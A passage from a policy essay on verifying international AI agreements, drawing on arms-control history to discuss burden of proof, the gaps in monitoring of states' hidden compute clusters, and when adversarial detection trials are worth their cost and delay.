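Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But inspections would also have revealed how his guards protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. They conclude that Iraq blocked inspections to protect the regime, while senior American officials took its refusal as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

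Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, and spies could easily see it under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that they would discover how weak its defences were.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but realised they could not accept them at home. Under the more limited final arrangement, a sensor at one Soviet factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted this, although the Americans understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

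People disagree about whether AI would be more like battleships or aircraft. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses of a technology make its military uses harder to limit. Harack and colleagues list it among studies that considered AI verification politically infeasible, and reply that such studies did not examine computing methods that protect private data. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the middle position that arms control for AI in general is unlikely, but that states could ban the development of superhuman AI without revealing much if they kept the relevant training clusters away from military computers.

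That separation would help at declared sites, but a search for secret ones could still take inspectors to military bases, mines and factories. Exaggerating an evasion scenario can therefore do harm, because a negotiator who takes it seriously will ask for more access. The other side may refuse for reasons unrelated to cheating, and there may be no agreement. Gan's model leaves out this risk, so it may overstate the benefit of paying for better monitoring.

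### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Proving that something exists is much easier than proving that it does not. For example, Harack and colleagues write that a state can show inspectors what a known research team is doing but cannot easily show that no secret team exists. No agreement will ever satisfy sceptics who demand proof that nobody is cheating, but supporters who ignore a scenario until someone shows that the whole operation works may learn of it only after a state has used it to cheat.

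The burden of proof can reasonably be divided into tasks that each side can do. People who raise an evasion scenario should specify its size, duration and likely gain, and name a result that would change their minds. Latter's theory met part of this standard, because an experiment could test it, but Lott's claim about 70 kt did not. Supporters of an agreement should show that monitors would probably detect a violation large enough to matter, early enough to respond.

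Neither side can reasonably demand certainty. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." They also imagine a system that works perfectly but covers only 80 percent of a state's computing hardware, and ask how much the remaining 20 percent matters. If the state has a million H100-equivalents, the unmonitored fifth could complete a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in about 72 days. This gap would be serious under a ban on large training runs, but it might be acceptable in an agreement that only slows the spread of commercial AI.

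Governments have set very different standards in the past. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without a verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. They waited decades to ban chemical weapons, until they had solved the problem of verification.

The standard should also depend on what would happen without an agreement. Someone who expects an unrestricted AI race to end in disaster can sensibly accept an agreement with considerable gaps. Someone who thinks the race is fairly safe, or that their own country will win it, will want much stronger assurance before giving it up. Better monitoring would resolve only part of their dispute, even though they may describe it as one about monitoring.

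### When is a trial worth its cost and delay?

The joint nuclear tests that Killian proposed in 1959 would have replaced some of the argument with evidence. Trials of hidden AI computing would be easier in one important respect, because they need not involve the forbidden activity. Chips in a hidden building can draw as much power and give off as much heat when training a harmless model as they would when training a dangerous one.

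A trial is worth holding only if the result could change a decision. If $p$ is the chance that it does, $B$ the benefit of the better decision and $C$ the full cost, including delay, the trial is worthwhile when

$$p\,B > C$$

If nobody would change their vote whatever the result, $p$ is zero and even a cheap trial is a waste of money. In 1999, few senators would have changed their votes because of a decoupling trial. A trial of hidden data centres could have more influence while governments are still deciding what size of cluster to regulate.

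Governments could measure how well a sensor works at a declared data centre by running a joint trial, in which both sides agree on the method and share the results. For secret sites, they need an adversarial trial, in which one team hides a cluster and another searches for it. The hiding team should have to buy the chips, arrange the power and bring in technicians, because those steps may expose a project that satellites would miss. The searchers should also examine places with no hidden cluster, so that the trial counts false alarms as well as missed sites.

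The equipment need not be very expensive. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 1,000 would cost about $31 million and 10,000 about $310 million. The organisers could also borrow the chips and return them afterwards.

A trial might overstate the value of satellite images, because searchers who know there may be something to find will look harder than officials on routine duty. It might also understate the value of whistleblowers, because an employee who would expose a real violation has no reason to expose an authorised exercise.

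Publishing the results could also help cheats, as officials feared with Latter's theory. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing detection rates while keeping the successful disguises secret. Avoiding trials would not keep a capable cheat ignorant. An attacker can secretly practise on copies of the monitoring equipment, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out, whereas a nuclear tester could not.

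Delay may be the biggest drawback. If computing capacity doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow sixteenfold in the two years that Killian wanted for his tests. By the end of an AI trial that long, the clusters it tested might no longer matter. Scher and colleagues also warn that waiting makes it more likely that AI hardware will spread and that AI systems will speed up AI research.

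Governments can avoid much of this delay by following Baker's advice to start with a limited monitoring system and expand it. They could register large data centres first, run trials of a few months each and lower the size limit as they learn what searchers can find. The most useful early trial would be to hide a cluster in an ordinary industrial building, where the evidence is weakest.
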